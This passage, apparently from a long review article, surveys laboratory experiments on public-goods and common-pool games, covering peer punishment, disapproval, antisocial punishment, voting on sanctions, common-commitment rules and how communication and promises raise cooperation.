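In the last seven rounds, groups that could impose fines contributed 31 tokens more per round than the basic groups, out of a possible 80. They earned about 14 tokens less per round than the basic groups in the first seven rounds and about 6 tokens more in the last seven, though that gain is well within what chance could produce. Punishment was no longer reducing earnings by then, but 40 rounds were not enough to show that it raised them. One reason may be that contributions in the basic groups unexpectedly recovered around round 20, which Sparks and colleagues cannot explain. Few other experiments run long enough to show whether such recoveries are common. Of 237 basic games in the meta-analysis by Burton-Chellew and West, only three lasted more than 30 rounds.

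### Disapproval in place of fines

If fines work because people dislike being criticized, groups could save money by criticizing people without fining them. Several short experiments had found that expressing disapproval raised contributions, sometimes as much as fines did. Sparks and colleagues suspected that this effect would fade once people learned that the disapproval had no further consequences.

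In the "public disapproval" groups, players could assign each other up to ten disapproval points after every round. Targets saw the total they had received, and the points cost nobody anything. Over the first seven rounds, contributions rose both in these groups and in the groups with fines, and the difference between the two was small and not statistically significant. Contributions then kept rising in the groups with fines but fell in the disapproval groups. By the last seven rounds the gap was 33 tokens per group per round, and the disapproval groups contributed no more than groups with no way to respond. Players assigned more disapproval points as the game went on, but the points had less and less effect.

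A fourth set of groups complicates this account. Their members also rated one another, but nobody ever saw the ratings, so contributions should have resembled those in the basic game. Instead, contributions began higher than in any other condition and did not fall significantly over the 40 rounds. If the result is real, groups can sustain contributions without fines or communication. Sparks and colleagues think it was a fluke, because the high contributions came from the first seven groups, while the last seven behaved like the basic groups. They chose this split only after seeing the result, and they recommend a replication. With 12 to 16 groups in each condition, a few unusual groups can change an average a lot.

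The main contrast, between fines and public disapproval late in the game, is too large and consistent to dismiss in the same way. How far it applies outside the laboratory depends on what disapproval leads to. The students were exchanging numbers on a screen with people they could neither identify nor avoid. Elsewhere, someone who ignores criticism may lose partners, trust or help, and Sparks and colleagues argue that people care about criticism because it usually signals such losses. On that view, disapproval and fines work better together than separately. They cite earlier experiments in which groups with both did better than groups with only one, and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's field studies of shared resources, where communities began with mild sanctions and kept heavier ones for repeat offenders.

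### Punishment aimed at the wrong people

Fines cannot improve behavior if they fall on people who already cooperate. Researchers call it antisocial punishment when a player punishes someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher did. It was rare in Zurich, and Fehr and Gächter drew several possible explanations from a questionnaire given after the sessions. Some players had made mistakes, and some very high contributors thought everyone else gave too little. Others wanted to finish ahead of their group. Free riders sometimes punished contributors because they expected contributors to fine them, or in revenge for fines in the previous round. Since the screens did not show who had imposed a fine, such revenge could easily hit the wrong person.

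Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran the same experiment in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). In some cities players punished almost only low contributors, and in others they punished high contributors about as much. Where this antisocial punishment was common, it could completely cancel the effect of punishment on cooperation. The effect in Zurich therefore depended partly on who was playing.

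Researchers disagree about how much the results depend on who is playing. Otto (2026) writes that cultural background accounts for most of the variation in cross-national cooperation experiments. Other researchers have found that the design of an experiment may matter more than the population. These claims are hard to compare because a study that varies only the population can't measure the effect of design, and vice versa.

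Revenge becomes a larger problem when players know who punished them. Nikos Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, added a stage in which players could punish their punishers. About a quarter of punishments drew retaliation. Contributors became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than in a game without punishment. Fehr and Gächter had excluded targeted revenge to get a clean measure of the willingness to punish. Their results therefore apply to settings where punishers can stay anonymous, but companies and governments can seldom impose a sanction without revealing themselves.

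Even well-targeted punishment can leave everyone worse off if it enforces wasteful behavior. Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, showed this by lowering the return on contributions until contributing no longer benefited the group. In groups of four, a marginal per-capita return (MPCR) of 0.25 means the group gets back exactly what a member puts in. At 0.2, the group gets back only 80 cents for every dollar, so selfish players and players who care about the whole group should both contribute nothing.

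Without punishment, players largely reached that conclusion. At an MPCR of 0.2, they contributed an average of 0.7 units a round without punishment and 3.4 with it. At 0.25, the averages were 1.6 and 5.6. Across both versions, 72 percent of players who could punish did so at least once, and most fines went from high contributors to low ones, as in a normal game. In the harmful version, where a fifth of each contributed unit was lost, the opportunity to punish reduced each player's earnings by 10.8 units over 20 rounds. The extra 2.7 units contributed per round would account for all of this, so the losses from fines seem to be additional.

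Players may have brought a rule from ordinary life, that everyone should chip in, to a game in which chipping in was harmful. To check, Abbink and colleagues showed the game's instructions to new participants and asked how appropriate each contribution would be. They paid for matching the most common answer, which gave participants a reason to report what others believed. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate, although it was the only choice that did not waste money.

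Participants who had read a record of 19 earlier rounds judged contributing nothing somewhat less harshly, although the difference was clear only for games without punishment. Among those who read records of games with punishment, participants who saw more fines condemned zero contributions more strongly. That correlation comes from only 30 people, but it suggests that fines can sustain a rule that players would otherwise drop.

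Abbink and colleagues cannot tell whether punishers were following a shared norm or a personal moral commitment to generosity, but the distinction makes no difference to the group's earnings. Punishment makes people do more of what the punishers approve of, so its value depends on whether the punishers are right about what helps the group. Punishers must also know what others contributed, which is harder when they have only error-prone signals to go on.

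### Varying 14 features at once

Each of these experiments changes one or two features of the game and fixes the rest, so it is hard to tell how often punishment is worth its cost. Comparing experiments is also difficult because a 50-round game in one laboratory and a 10-round game in another may also differ in group size, stakes and participants. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) varied 14 features together, with 7,100 online participants. *Science* published the study in April 2026, with the same headline figures, as *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2026).

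The experiments came in pairs of games that were identical except that only one allowed punishment. Groups had between 2 and 20 members and played between 1 and 30 rounds, with an MPCR from 0.06 to 0.7. The games also varied in whether players could chat, knew which round was the last, could reward one another, and could see who had punished whom. A punisher paid 1 to 4 coins for each unit of punishment, and the target lost 1 to 4 coins for every coin spent.

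The first wave covered 320 conditions in 160 pairs, spread evenly over the possible combinations, with one game in each condition. The second covered 20 new pairs that the researchers chose at random and registered in advance, with 8 to 12 games in each condition. The researchers designed the first wave to find patterns across many settings and the second to test those patterns with more precise measurements.

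To compare games with such different payoffs, Alsobay and colleagues used normalized efficiency, which is 0 when nobody contributes and 1 when everyone contributes everything, with no fines or rewards in either case:

normalized efficiency = (actual earnings − earnings if nobody contributes) ÷ (earnings if everyone contributes fully − earnings if nobody contributes)

In the earlier example of three contributors and a free rider, the group earns 116 tokens before punishment and 99.8 after it. Full cooperation would earn 128 and no cooperation 80. Punishment reduces ordinary efficiency from 91 to 78 percent and normalized efficiency from 0.75 to 0.41. The normalized measure gives a better idea of how much of the possible gain from cooperation is lost to punishment.

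| Outcome, without and with punishment | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 73% → 80% | 74% → 82% |
| Average normalized efficiency | 0.71 → 0.63 | 0.72 → 0.68 |
| Setting with the largest loss | 0.78 → 0.44 | 0.72 → 0.40 |
| Setting with the largest gain | 0.56 → 0.80 | 0.63 → 0.81 |

Punishment raised contributions and lowered earnings on average. The loss in the second wave was smaller and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056), so the average loss is less certain than the average rise in contributions. Groups without punishment were already contributing nearly three-quarters of their endowments, far more than in Zurich. Many of them could chat or reward one another, and punishment had less free riding to correct.

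The effects behind these averages range from a 44 percent loss in efficiency to a 43 percent gain. Both extremes are probably overstated, because the largest and smallest of 20 estimates are usually extreme partly by luck. Alsobay and colleagues calculate that real differences between settings account for only about a third of the variation in their estimates. The 43 percent gain is also less precise than the second-wave estimates, because it comes from the first wave, where each condition ran once and the researchers had to average over clusters of similar games. The largest gain in the second wave was 29 percent. Still, punishment clearly helped in some settings and did serious damage in others.

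### Predicting where punishment helps

Alsobay and colleagues then tested whether anyone could tell these settings apart in advance. They fitted statistical models to the first wave and used them to predict how efficient each of the 20 new games would be with punishment, given its rules and its efficiency without punishment. The best model was an elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks the weights of features that add little to the prediction. It considered pairs of features as well as single ones. They also asked 500 laypeople and 53 academics, six of whom had published on public-goods games, to make the same predictions.

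They scored the forecasts by how much they improved on simply guessing the average efficiency with punishment in the first wave. A score of 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect prediction. The model scored 0.53, the laypeople's average forecast 0.05 and the experts' average forecast 0.02. None of the 553 individuals beat the model.

The experts' result is less damning than it sounds, because most of the 53 were social scientists from a general forecasting platform, not specialists in these games, and the model had data from 160 pairs of games on the same software. With only 20 games to predict, the evidence that the model beat the experts' average is also statistically borderline, although its lead over every individual is striking. The test does show that knowing the literature did not help the academics predict, since decades of experiments had identified many features that matter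 but not how to combine them.

The most important feature was whether players could chat. When Alsobay and colleagues shuffled that information, the model's error rose by 60 percent. Chat consistently made punishment more effective, perhaps because players could agree on whom to fine and why. The next most important feature was whether tokens began in the shared account or in players' private accounts, and shuffling it raised the error by 18 percent. Starting tokens in the shared account made punishment more effective if players could withdraw any amount, and less effective if they had to withdraw all or nothing.

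In the newer study, longer games made punishment more effective only if players could talk. Gächter, Renner and Sefton had found clear benefits over 50 rounds, but the newer study's longest games lasted 30, which may be too short for silent groups to recover their losses. The 40-round groups in Guelph, who also played in silence, had only just recovered theirs. A group that cannot talk may need a very long game before punishment raises its earnings, and talking may shorten the time needed.

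The cost of punishing and the size of the fine, which earlier researchers had studied closely, hardly affected the model's predictions. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that the setting may matter more than these details, but they warn that the model may have fitted chance patterns in the first wave of data. Another possible explanation is that the model predicted earnings. A heavier fine deters more free riding but destroys more money each time someone uses it, so the two effects on earnings can cancel out. If so, a group that is losing money on punishment cannot count on harsher fines to reverse the loss. Agreement about whom to punish would probably help more, whether members reach it by talking or by leaving the decision to an enforcer.

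## Will groups create and pay for an enforcer?

An enforcer who fines free riders under a fixed rule could avoid several problems of peer punishment. Fines would not depend on anyone's temper, fewer would fall on contributors, and no player would face revenge for imposing them. But somebody has to pay the enforcer, and group members who do not pay benefit too.

Suppose an enforcer in the earlier four-player game, with an MPCR of 0.4, costs 6 tokens a round and gets everyone to contribute everything. If all four players share the cost, each earns 30.5 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. If only three pay, they earn 30 each and the fourth earns 32. Enforcement is therefore a public good, as peer punishment is, and social scientists call the temptation to let others provide it the second-order free-rider problem. The temptation is much greater if a player who doesn't pay also escapes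 the fines, because that player can then contribute nothing and earn 44, like any lone free rider.

*An individualistic approach to institution formation* (Ramalingam et al., 2014) describes a 1986 study in which Toshio Yamagishi let players in a public-goods game voluntarily fund a sanctioning institution. Under such pooled sanctions, players pay before they know whether anyone will free ride, much as a town pays its police in a year without crime. Peer punishers pay only when they punish, so pooled sanctions compare worst with peer punishment when people would have cooperated anyway.

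Later experiments suggest that groups pay for enforcement when it is cheap. In *Civic Engagement as a Second-Order Public Good*, Kamei, Putterman and Tyran designed a two-level game in which players could build a system of sanctions against free riding through "civic engagement". Engagement stayed high when it cost little compared with the benefits of the public good.

### Moving to a group with sanctions

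People can also choose enforcement by moving to a group that has it. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach tested this in 2006 with 84 participants in seven populations of 12. In each of 30 rounds, players chose between a group whose members could punish and reward one another and a group without sanctions. They then played a public-goods game with everyone who had made the same choice. Each player started with 20 tokens, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6. Everyone then received another 20 tokens. Members of the sanctioning group could spend each of these to take three tokens from another member or give them one. Players saw the results of both groups before choosing again.

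| | With sanctions | Without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of players, first round | 37% | 63% |
| Average contribution, first round | 13.0 | 7.2 |
| Average earnings, first round | 39.2 | 44.3 |
| Share of players, last round | 93% | 7% |
| Average contribution, last round | 19.3 | 3.2 |
| Average earnings, last round | 51.4 | 41.9 |

Players in the sanctioning group earned less than those in the group without sanctions at first, when fines were costing them money, but more after the fifth round. By the end they were earning close to the 52 tokens that full cooperation would bring. Gürerk and colleagues described the other group as "fully depopulated", although six of the 84 players were still in it in the last round.

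*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 participants in seven European laboratories. The main results held in five. In Oxford, only 64 percent of players ended up in the sanctioning group, and in both Oxford and Warsaw its members did not earn significantly more in the last round. The initial reluctance did not replicate, since 53 to 69 percent of players chose sanctions in the first round. Joining did not guarantee cooperation. In Valencia, 92 percent of players ended up with sanctions but contributed only 10.7 tokens on average.

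These experiments used peer punishment, so they show that people will live under sanctions, but not that people will pay for an enforcer. Only 22 percent of high contributors paid to punish low contributors in the original experiment, and 16 to 30 percent did in the replications. The rest benefited from punishment that others paid for, but a punishing minority was usually enough to sustain cooperation.

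### Organizations that bind only their members

*Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) points out that when players in an experiment choose whether to join a sanctioning group, they cannot free ride on other people's decision to join. Each group shares only its own public good, so players have to join the sanctioning group and risk its fines to benefit from its contributions. A country that stays out of a climate treaty, however, still benefits from the signatories' emission cuts.

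Kosfeld and colleagues gave that option to students in Amsterdam, who played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. In each round, players first said whether they were willing to join an organization that would automatically contribute all 20 of each member's tokens. Those who were willing then learned how many others were too, and voted on whether to go ahead. A single vote against stopped it. If the organization went ahead, its members shared a cost of 2 tokens, while outsiders contributed whatever they liked.

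| MPCR | Players willing to join | Each member would earn | Each outsider would earn | Share that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 15.0 | 36 | 3% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 23.3 | 44 | 23% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 31.5 | – | 69% |
| 0.65 | 2 | 25.0 | 46 | 38% |
| 0.65 | 3 | 38.3 | 59 | 37% |
| 0.65 | 4 | 51.5 | – | 91% |

*Earnings in tokens if outsiders contribute nothing. Without an organization or any contributions, everyone earns 20.*

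Selfish players should form the smallest organization that earns each member more than 20 tokens, which means three members at an MPCR of 0.4 and two at 0.65. If all four players are willing to join at 0.4, any one of them can drop out and earn 44 tokens, because the other three still gain by forming the organization. Nobody else can then safely drop out, because an organization of two would lose money and so would not form.

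But about three-quarters of the organizations that players formed included all four of them, and players usually rejected smaller ones, even when members would have earned more than 20 tokens. Coordination mistakes do not seem to explain this, because players who volunteered to join thought, on average, that there was a better than 60 percent chance that everyone would.

Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the rejections to fairness, using Fehr and Schmidt's model. In the model, a player subtracts from her own earnings the average amount by which the others out-earn her, multiplied by a weight. In an organization of three at an MPCR of 0.4, the outsider earns 20.7 tokens more than a member does and the other two members earn the same as her, so her average gap is 6.9 tokens. Rejecting the organization costs her 3.3 tokens, so she rejects it if her weight is about 0.48 or more. At an MPCR of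 0.65, rejection costs 18.3 tokens, so the weight would have to be several times as large. Players did accept organizations of three more often at the higher return, as the model predicts.

Rejecting an organization also cost players less than these figures suggest, because they still contributed something when none formed. At an MPCR of 0.4, they gave 4.2 tokens on average, which left each with about 22.5, only 0.8 tokens less than each member of a three-player organization would have earned. At 0.65, players without an organization earned about 33.6 on average, compared with the 25 that each member of a two-player organization would have received. Some rejections may therefore have been sound choices by players who cared only about money.

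Others may have rejected an organization of three as a bargaining tactic, to make the fourth player join in the next round, since the groups were fixed. At an MPCR of 0.4, her joining would be worth more than 8 tokens a round to each of the others. We cannot tell this motive apart from a dislike of being exploited in this experiment, and a player may well have both.

The chance to form organizations raised average contributions from 5.0 to 10.6 tokens at an MPCR of 0.4. At 0.65, the increase was only from 12.4 to 14.1 and was not statistically significant, because players already contributed a lot without organizations. When no organization formed at 0.65, players contributed 8.5 tokens, less than in groups that never had the option, although this difference was only marginally significant. A failed attempt to form an organization may therefore lower contributions.

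Requiring everyone to join is much riskier in a larger group. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) found that institutions almost never formed when they increased group size from four to eight or twelve. One reason may be that unanimity is less likely with more members. If each player independently agrees with 90 percent probability, a group of four reaches unanimity 66 percent of the time, a group of eight 43 percent and a group of twelve 28 percent.

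### Voting on formal sanctions

A majority vote prevents holdouts, because the losing side also has to pay for the enforcer and obey the rules. *Self-Organization for Collective Action* (Markussen, Putterman and Tyran, 2011; final version in *The Review of Economic Studies*, 2014) used such votes with 260 participants in Copenhagen, who played in fixed groups of five with an MPCR of 0.4. After four rounds without sanctions, each group voted six times. Each time, it chose between two of three systems (no sanctions, peer punishment and formal sanctions) and played the next four rounds under the winning one.

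Under formal sanctions, players automatically lost part of every token they kept. Keeping a token rather than contributing it gains a player 0.6, so a fine of 0.8 per token should deter a selfish player, but a fine of 0.4 should not. Every member also paid a fixed fee of 2 or 8 tokens each round, even if nobody was fined. These fees are 10 and 40 percent of the 20 tokens each member would gain if the group went from contributing nothing to contributing everything. If nobody would otherwise contribute, the stronger fine is worth either fee.

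The fee mattered more than this reasoning implies. In their first vote between formal sanctions and none, over 70 percent of groups chose the strong fine when the fee was 2 tokens, but fewer than 20 percent did when it was 8. At the low fee, nearly 60 percent chose even the weak fine. In the last vote, between formal sanctions and peer punishment, 57 percent of groups chose the strong fine at the low fee and about a third did at the high fee.

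Groups had good reason to refuse the high fee. The stronger fine raised contributions to about 19 tokens, but groups without sanctions already contributed more than 11. With five players and an MPCR of 0.4, each member earns one more token when everyone contributes one more. The fine therefore raised each member's earnings by about 8 tokens, roughly the same as the 8-token fee. An enforcer is worth only what it adds to the cooperation that would happen anyway, which may be much less than the full gain from cooperating.

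Peer punishment became more popular as players gained experience. In the first vote, about 80 percent of groups chose no sanctions over peer punishment, but in the fourth, between half and two-thirds chose peer punishment, depending on the treatment. Over the second half of the experiment, peer punishment brought groups a net benefit in all four treatments, while formal sanctions did so only when the fine was strong and the fee low. But these Danish groups aimed most of their punishment at low contributors. Formal sanctions might compare better where people often punish high contributors, as in some of the cities that Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter studied.

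Markussen and colleagues also imposed some of the systems on groups without a vote. Peer punishment and the weak fine seemed to work better when groups had chosen them. Voting for a fine too small to deter anyone may signal that members intend to cooperate, which conditional cooperators would respond to.

### Binding everyone to the lowest proposal

A majority of rival states or companies usually cannot bind the rest, so rivals need rules that each will accept voluntarily. Under a common-commitment rule, each participant proposes a minimum contribution for everyone, and the lowest proposal takes effect.

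Suppose three of the four players in the basic game propose 20 tokens. If the fourth proposes 5, everyone contributes 5 and earns 23. If she also proposes 20, everyone earns 32. In the ordinary game, she could earn 41 by contributing 5 while the others contributed 20. The rule removes that option because her low proposal also lowers what the others must give.

She risks nothing by proposing 20. If another player proposes 8, the minimum is 8 whether she proposes 8, 12 or 20, and she never has to contribute more than anyone else in the agreement. If the others also propose high amounts, she earns more with a high proposal than with a low one. This incentive disappears if only two players take part, because each gets back only 0.8 tokens for every token they both contribute. The rule also does not solve the participation problem, since a player who stays out while the other three commit to 20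 still earns 44.

In *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) compared this rule with two others in an experiment with 500 participants in Munich. Groups of four negotiated for three minutes before investing in a shared project, and players joined new groups in each of five rounds. In the main experiment, players differed in their endowments and how much they gained from the project. Some groups negotiated individual pledges, as countries did for the Paris Agreement. Others had to agree unanimously on a separate commitment for each player, as in the Kyoto negotiations.

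| What players negotiated | Share who took part | Investment, binding agreements | Investment, non-binding agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual pledges | 83% | 45% | 34% |
| A separate commitment for each | 88% | 48% | 34% |
| One minimum for all | 82% | 83% | 52% |

*Investment as a share of the best level for the group. Participation is for binding agreements.*

The common minimum clearly did best, and participation was about as high as with individual pledges. Groups that negotiated separate commitments did badly mainly because only 43 percent reached an agreement. Each player wanted the others to take on more, and there was no obvious split to settle on. The groups that did agree committed to 87 percent of the best level.

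In a further experiment, Schmidt and Ockenfels gave all four players the same payoffs, which made equal contributions the obvious split. The common minimum then no longer outperformed separate commitments, with investment at 57 and 58 percent. The rule therefore seems to help mainly by giving parties with different payoffs a single number to discuss.

Although the players in the main experiment differed, they wanted similar levels of cooperation. Two of them stopped benefiting once total investment passed 300 units (an average of 75 each), and the other two once it passed 340 (85 each). A party that wanted no cooperation would propose zero and bind everyone to it. Schmidt and Ockenfels recognize this danger for a treaty among nearly 200 countries. They suggest that a few major economies could start with a common carbon price and later use border taxes or financial support to bring in others.

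Evidence from outside the standard laboratory is limited. Schmidt and Ockenfels cite less controlled studies that also favor common commitments, including *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations* by Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt. Schmidt is an author of both studies, so the Model United Nations experiment is not a fully independent test.

### What the experimenters supplied

Players in these experiments decided whether to accept an enforcer, but they never had to build one that worked. The software imposed every formal fine and made members keep every binding commitment. Kosfeld and colleagues also ran a version in which members could break the rule, but a reliable fine made doing so unprofitable. Players learned more slowly than when contributions were automatic, but the results were otherwise similar.

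Under the common minimum, removing enforcement altogether cut investment from 83 percent of the best level to 52 percent, even though players without enforcement had committed to 78 percent. The rule gives players a reason to make ambitious proposals, but it gives selfish players no reason to honor them. Even so, investment under the non-binding common minimum was slightly higher than under binding individual pledges.

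The software also had an exact record of what everyone had contributed. A real enforcer has to carry out inspections, which cost money even when nobody is cheating, just as the fixed fee in Copenhagen was due whether or not anyone cheated. Most groups there refused to pay 40 percent of the potential gain for a system that fined every violation. An enforcer that missed some violations would be worth even less to them.

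Finally, Kosfeld and colleagues' players could stay out of the next round's organization, but they could not leave the current one once the others had committed. Governments can often withdraw from treaties, and some left the Kyoto Protocol. In the Amsterdam game with an MPCR of 0.4, a member of a four-player organization earned 31.5 tokens by staying. If she could have left while the other three remained committed, she would have earned 44.

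## What does communication add if promises are not binding?

Without an enforcer, an agreement among players is only an exchange of promises. Game theorists call this cheap talk, meaning communication that is not binding and does not directly affect payoffs, and they expect it to change nothing in a one-round public-goods game. A selfish player earns the most by keeping every token, whatever anyone has promised. Players who plan to cheat can make the same promises as those who don't, so listeners have no reason to believe a promise.

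The argument assumes that everyone is selfish and expects others to be selfish too. But conditional cooperators contribute if they expect others to, so a credible promise is useful to them. Non-binding promises could therefore raise contributions if some players dislike breaking their word, or if enough players think that others do.

### Talk and fines in a shared resource

Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Communication and Free-Riding Behavior*, found that groups did significantly better in the standard game when they could talk. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, compared promises, sanctions and a combination of the two. Their participants shared a common-pool resource, which, like a fishery, loses value when people overuse it. Cooperating in this game means taking less rather than giving more.

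In the experiment Ostrom (2005) describes, eight players each split 10 or 25 tokens per round between a safe investment, which paid 5 cents a token, and a shared resource, which paid 23 − 0.25X cents a token when the group put in X tokens. The group does best at 36 tokens, when each token in the resource earns 14 cents. But a player who adds another token keeps what it earns, while the other seven bear most of the loss from the lower return per token. Selfish players end up putting in 64 tokens in total, when each token earns 7 cents and the group makes about 40 percent of the maximum possible gain over the safe investment.

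Players began with ten rounds without talking. In the repeated-talk experiments, they then sat in a circle before each new round to discuss what to do, and returned to their terminals to decide in private. After each round they saw only the group's total, so they could tell that somebody had cheated but not who. In other experiments, players could pay 5 to 20 cents to fine someone 10 to 80 cents.

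| Condition | Tokens per player | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| No talk or fines | 10 | 37% |
| Talk before every round | 10 | Close to 100% |
| No talk or fines | 25 | −3% |
| Talk before every round | 25 | 62% |
| Fines without talk | 25 | 39%, but no improvement after the cost of fines |
| One discussion, then fines | 25 | 85%, or 69% after the cost of fines |
| Discussion, group adopts its own fines | 25 | 93% |
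| Discussion, group declines fines | 25 | 56% |

Talk achieved much more than fines did alone. It worked less well when players had 25 tokens than when they had 10, probably because cheating could do more damage. Suppose seven players keep to the level that is best for the group, an average of 4.5 tokens each. A selfish eighth player with 10 tokens would put in all 10, which cuts the others' gain by 15 percent. With 25 tokens, she would put in about 20, which cuts it by more than 40 percent. Players broke their agreements in 5 percent of decisions when they had 10 tokens and in 13 percent when they had 25.

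Groups dealt with cheats by complaining about them. One player announced that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon", and such remarks were often enough to make an unidentified cheat keep to the agreement again. The disapproval points in Guelph lost their effect over 40 rounds, but those players had made no promises to each other, whereas Ostrom's players could point to a specific promise and renew it before the next round.

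The bottom two rows of the table come from six groups of experienced players who discussed whether to have fines and how large to make them. The four groups that adopted fines rarely needed them. Their members broke the agreement in only 4 percent of decisions, compared with 42 percent in the two groups that declined. Some of that difference may exist because groups that can agree on fines are also better at keeping agreements. Six groups are too few to separate this from the effect of the fines.

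Rules imposed from outside can sustain cooperation less well than talking does. In an experiment by Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis that Ostrom describes, villagers in rural Colombia chose how many months to spend gathering wood in a forest. Some groups had a rule limiting everyone to the level that was best for the group, and each person had a 1-in-16 chance of being inspected each round. These groups took more from the forest than groups that had no such rule but could talk. Cardenas and colleagues concluded that weak outside control had displaced concern for the group.

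### From conversation to numbers on a screen

The form of communication can matter as much as having any at all. In *Communication and Punishment in Voluntary Contribution Experiments*, Bochet, Page and Putterman (2002) compared three forms among Brown University students, who played ten rounds in fixed groups of four with an MPCR of 0.4. Some groups talked face to face for five minutes, only before the first round. Others used an anonymous chat room before rounds 1, 4 and 7. In a third version, players could only type "possible" contributions before each round and revise them as the others' numbers appeared. Each form also had a version in which players could pay 25 cents to fine another player a dollar.

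| What players could do | Average contribution | Final-round contribution | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither communicate nor fine | 48% | 19% | 12.9 |
| Exchange numbers | 47% | 20% | 12.9 |
| Chat online | 81% | 52% | 14.9 |
| Talk face to face | 96% | 78% | 15.8 |
| Fine | 69% | 61% | 12.5 |
| Fine and chat online | 96% | 88% | 14.9 |
| Fine and talk face to face | 98% | 89% | 15.7 |

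*Earnings per round in experimental dollars. Players earn 10 each if nobody contributes and 16 if everyone contributes everything.*

After a single conversation, 25 of 32 players still contributed everything in the last round, when nobody could reward or punish them for it. Adding fines raised contributions further in the chat groups but did not raise earnings in any version of the experiment. Players who could chat rarely proposed using fines, and some thought the experimenters had included them as a trap. Chat can make fines less wasteful without making them worth having, especially when groups already contribute nearly everything, so these results may be compatible with the finding by Alsobay and colleagues that chat was the best predictor of whether punishment raised earnings.

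Contributions dropped in the rounds just before a scheduled chat and recovered after it, which suggests that some players cheated when they knew they would soon have a chance to repair the damage. One player cut their contribution from 10 to nothing in such a round, then begged the others to believe it was a typing error.

Exchanging numbers made no difference on average, but some groups used the numbers to settle on high contributions. In other groups, players announced high numbers to mislead the rest, and these groups cooperated even less than the worst groups that couldn't communicate.

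Jeannette Brosig, Axel Ockenfels and Joachim Weimann concluded instead that players need to see each other's faces. As Bochet and colleagues describe the Brosig experiment, video conferences worked about as well as meeting in person, but an audio link raised cooperation only slightly. The Brown chat groups contributed a lot without seeing each other's faces. However, they sat in the same room and knew their partners were among the people around them, while Brosig and her colleagues kept their participants apart. Chat also leaves a record that everyone reads in the same order, which an audio link does not.

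Reviews of the literature find that communication raises cooperation substantially, and more so when people meet in person. David Sally's 1995 review of 37 experiments found that communication affected cooperation more than any other feature of the design. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 estimates and found an average effect of 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, an average player who can communicate cooperates more than about five-sixths of those who can't. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages. Whether groups communicated before or during a repeated game made no significant difference. *Institutions and cooperation*, a later and much larger meta-analysis covering six decades of experiments and nearly 230,000 participants, also found that communication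 and sanctions were the features that raised cooperation most.

### Why talk works

Janssen, Lee and Tyson list five possible reasons why communication helps. It may create a group identity, improve players' understanding of the game, help them judge who will cooperate, let them commit to a plan, or establish norms. A normal conversation does several of these at once, so experimenters who want to separate them have to restrict what people can say.

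He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, studied the effect of communication on cooperation between pairs of participants in Amsterdam. Each participant chose once whether to cooperate. They earned 8 each if both cooperated and 4 each if neither did. If only one cooperated, that person earned nothing and the other earned 12. The experiment had four versions, which differed in what happened before participants chose.

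| Before choosing, partners | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| Did not meet | 21% |
| Met in silence for 10 seconds | 24% |
| Talked for two minutes without making promises | 43% |
| Talked for two minutes without restrictions | 77% |

Players in the first version also met their partners, but only after choosing, so everyone knew they would face the person they had helped or cheated. With worries about reputation controlled for in this way, seeing the partner beforehand added almost nothing. Earlier experiments also give little support to group identity as an explanation. In a 1977 experiment by Robyn Dawes and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, 35 percent cooperated after talking about unrelated topics, compared with 27 percent after no conversation.

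Better understanding of the game cannot explain much of the effect in Amsterdam either. The game had two choices and four outcomes, so players had little to explain to each other. Explanation probably matters more in Ostrom's commons, where groups had to work out that 36 tokens was the best total. Even in the simpler public-goods game at Brown, players used about a quarter of their task-related chat messages to discuss the best strategy, and most of the rest to express commitment or encourage the group.

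Promises seem to matter more. In the unrestricted version, 54 of the 61 players who made a promise cooperated, compared with 3 of the 13 who made none. But people who already intend to cooperate may be more willing to promise. In a different game, Ismayilov and Potters found that people tended to keep their promises even when they knew that their partner had never received the message. The study by He and colleagues avoids part of this problem by comparing whole treatments. Allowing promises raised cooperation by 34 percentage points, about 60 percent of the full effect of talk.

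A promise can raise cooperation by making the speaker feel bound or by making the listener more optimistic. To separate the two effects, He and colleagues asked players how likely their partner was to cooperate. They then calculated that 62 percent of players in the unrestricted version would have cooperated if they had behaved like players with the same expectations in the other versions. The actual rate was 15 points higher. He and colleagues attribute this difference, about a quarter of the total effect, to commitment, and the other three-quarters to players' judgments of whether their partner would cooperate.

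That split understates the importance of promises, because promises often led players to expect cooperation. It also depends on players reporting their expectations accurately. Someone who has decided to cheat may say that her partner will cheat too, to justify herself, as He and colleagues acknowledge. They point out, though, that when partners could talk, players' expectations helped predict what their partners would do.

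The failure of numerical proposals at Brown suggests that agreeing on a plan isn't enough by itself. Players could see that everyone had proposed contributing 10, but a number described as "possible" is hardly a promise. Sally concluded that messages matter only because they can convey promises. In *Leading by Words*, Koukoumelis, Levati and Weisser (2009) let one member send a message to the rest of the group, who could not reply. Contributions rose substantially and varied less, and the effect of a single message lasted. An exchange of promises is therefore not necessary, which challenges part of Sally's conclusion, though the sender could still make a promise of her own and propose a plan.

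### Exhortation without promises

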